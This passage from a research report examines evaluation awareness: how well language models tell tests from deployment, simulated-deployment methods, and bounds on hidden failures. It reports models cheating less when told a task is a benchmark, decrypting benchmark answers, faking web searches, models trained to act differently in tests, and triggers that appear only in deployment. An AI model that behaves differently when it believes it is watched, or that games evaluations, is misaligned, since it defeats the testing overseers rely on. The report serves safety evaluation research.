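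The choice of real transcripts also affects how well a detector scores. In a separate experiment, six models judged real conversations produced by all six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most like deployment. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. A detector's score can therefore rise or fall because it recognizes a writing style, which is unrelated to whether the conversation was a test.

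### Building more realistic tests

The UK AI Security Institute tried to make its tests harder to recognize. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, started from Petri, an open-source program in which one language model simulates the user and the tools for another. They examined how Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, communicates with its servers to give the simulation realistic tools and instructions. They then summarized the tasks from their own staff's Claude Code sessions and ran those tasks through the simulation.

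When shown a real session and a simulated one side by side, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. If we treat this as an AUC of 0.62, its distinguishing advantage is about 0.17, where guessing would give 0. A score below chance doesn't guarantee that the sessions are indistinguishable, because a distinguisher that is reliably wrong becomes useful when its answers are reversed.

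Even with the improved simulation, models could still distinguish tests of whether they would sabotage safety research from the staff's ordinary sessions, and they often pointed to the high stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore separate clues in the environment, such as an implausible tool response, from clues in the task itself. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

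Clues in the task would do no harm if real users brought the same tasks equally often. A sabotage test should be compared with a real task whose stakes are equally high, but Souly and colleagues point out that developers probably don't yet use models for many such tasks. Testers then have no real examples for the game in the cases where a failure would matter most. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by the four models they tested, but they acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when confident that it wouldn't be caught.

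OpenAI avoids invented tasks by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify the resulting transcripts:

- It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests.
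- It labelled 5.12% of simulated ones as tests.
- It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests in each of six groups of ordinary evaluations, which ranged from mathematics problems to tests for scheming.

The detector's advantage in telling tests from real deployment is about 0.94 for ordinary evaluations and 0.0026 for simulated deployment. If no policy could do better than 0.0026, simulated deployment would give a useful guarantee: a model that failed in 0.1% of simulated conversations would fail in at most 0.36% of real ones.

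Agents are harder to simulate because they read files and call services whose contents change. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the responses of these files and services, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then gave a second model a real continuation and a simulated one, and it had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With these, the second model picked the simulation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

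### Failures rarer than ε

A small advantage can still hide a large error about a rare failure. One of the behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Their simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Yet the difference between the two rates is only 0.03 percentage points, while an advantage of 0.0026 permits a difference of 0.26 points. (The 0.0026 comes from GPT-5.2, so this comparison only illustrates the size of the gap.)

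A model could also misbehave only when its input contains a sign that appears in one in 10,000 real tasks and never in a test. Its distinguishing advantage would be 0.0001, but at a million tasks a day it would misbehave about 100 times a day.

A limit on ratios would be more useful for rare failures. If no situation is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing, whatever the model does, then no failure is more than k times as common in deployment as in testing. This simple derivation is this report's own, and the result resembles the guarantee that a quantilizer gives. But no AUC can establish such a limit, and k is infinite if the tests leave out even one kind of situation that occurs in deployment.

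Williams and colleagues' method may come closer to a low k than invented tests do, because it samples situations from real use. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the production system, and estimate that without these the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The method cannot sample uses that only a new model makes possible, and it cannot reliably find very rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

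### Looking for a better distinguisher

The bound requires a value of ε that holds for every policy in the class, but an experiment measures the advantage of only one distinguisher. The result is therefore only a lower bound on the advantage of the best distinguisher. The first simulator for power traces looked convincing until other researchers tried a different test.

Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper bound on evaluation awareness, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This is reasonable for how a current model behaves on its own, but it doesn't bound the game, because better questions raised the scores in their own experiments. They also mention that a model might answer dishonestly, which nobody has tested in this setting. Their judges read finished transcripts, whereas an agent can run commands during a task to look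 for signs of a simulation.

Counting how often a model mentions a test is a much weaker measure of whether it recognises the test than asking it directly. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's written reasoning never revealed that it took the coding benchmark SWE-Bench for a safety test, but when asked, the model labelled 100% of those transcripts as tests. In the tests for scheming, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested 26.8% of the time, but when asked, it labelled 99.99% of the transcripts as tests.

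Souly and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared two models. With reasoning switched on, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. But when they asked both models to identify the tests, Opus 4.5 did at least as well as Sonnet 4.5. A tester who relied only on how often the models mentioned tests would have wrongly concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was better at recognizing them.

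Developers know that models may recognize tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except on a jailbreak evaluation, but the report warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

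Researchers can also look for the distinction inside a model. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell tests from deployment using the internal activity of 15 models, which ranged from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The signal grew with model size according to a power law. Anthropic reported that evaluations and real use appear largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations.

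An agent that remembers earlier tasks can combine weak clues. If q independent tasks are either all tests or all real, its advantage is at most qε, which we can show by replacing tests with real tasks one at a time. With ε = 0.0026, this limit reaches 1 after 385 tasks. A guarantee for an agent with a long memory must therefore specify how many tasks it covers, just as q-sim limits how many traces the attacker may see.

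### Does recognizing a test change what a model does?

A high advantage removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that the model behaves differently in tests. A model could recognize every test and still act exactly as it would in deployment. Anthropic asks for this consistency in the document that sets out Claude's intended values. Claude is free to point out that something looks like a test but should behave the same either way, as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains.

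Recognising a test sometimes clearly affects a model's behaviour. BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. In those cases, its score did not measure its ability to search.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

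*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did. A correct description of the purpose moved their success rates in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

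This may help explain the Fable 5.2 result, because the added line revealed both that the task was a test and that the benchmark measured behaviour. It also means that evaluation awareness can make a model look less safe than it is. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue past a warning that would stop it in real use.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments that edited models' reasoning. Removing the sentences in which a model considered whether it was in a test made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting such sentences into other transcripts made it less common. The effect was clear but incomplete. However, *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which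 similar edits had little effect on open-weight models.

Editing a model's reasoning may leave its underlying policy in place. Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrated this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models they had deliberately trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

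Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity that are associated with evaluation awareness. According to the system card passages that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. One explanation is that the model behaves better when it treats a situation as a possible test. Another is that checking for a test is part of how it recognizes suspicious requests, in which case it would also do this in real use and the intervention would have removed a genuine safeguard.

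Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. As cheema reports, it found them in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The system card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Hsu and Arnesen measure that difference directly by comparing tests with real use, and OpenAI has begun to track it. This comparison requires the model to be in use already, but it doesn't require a limit on what every possible distinguisher could do.
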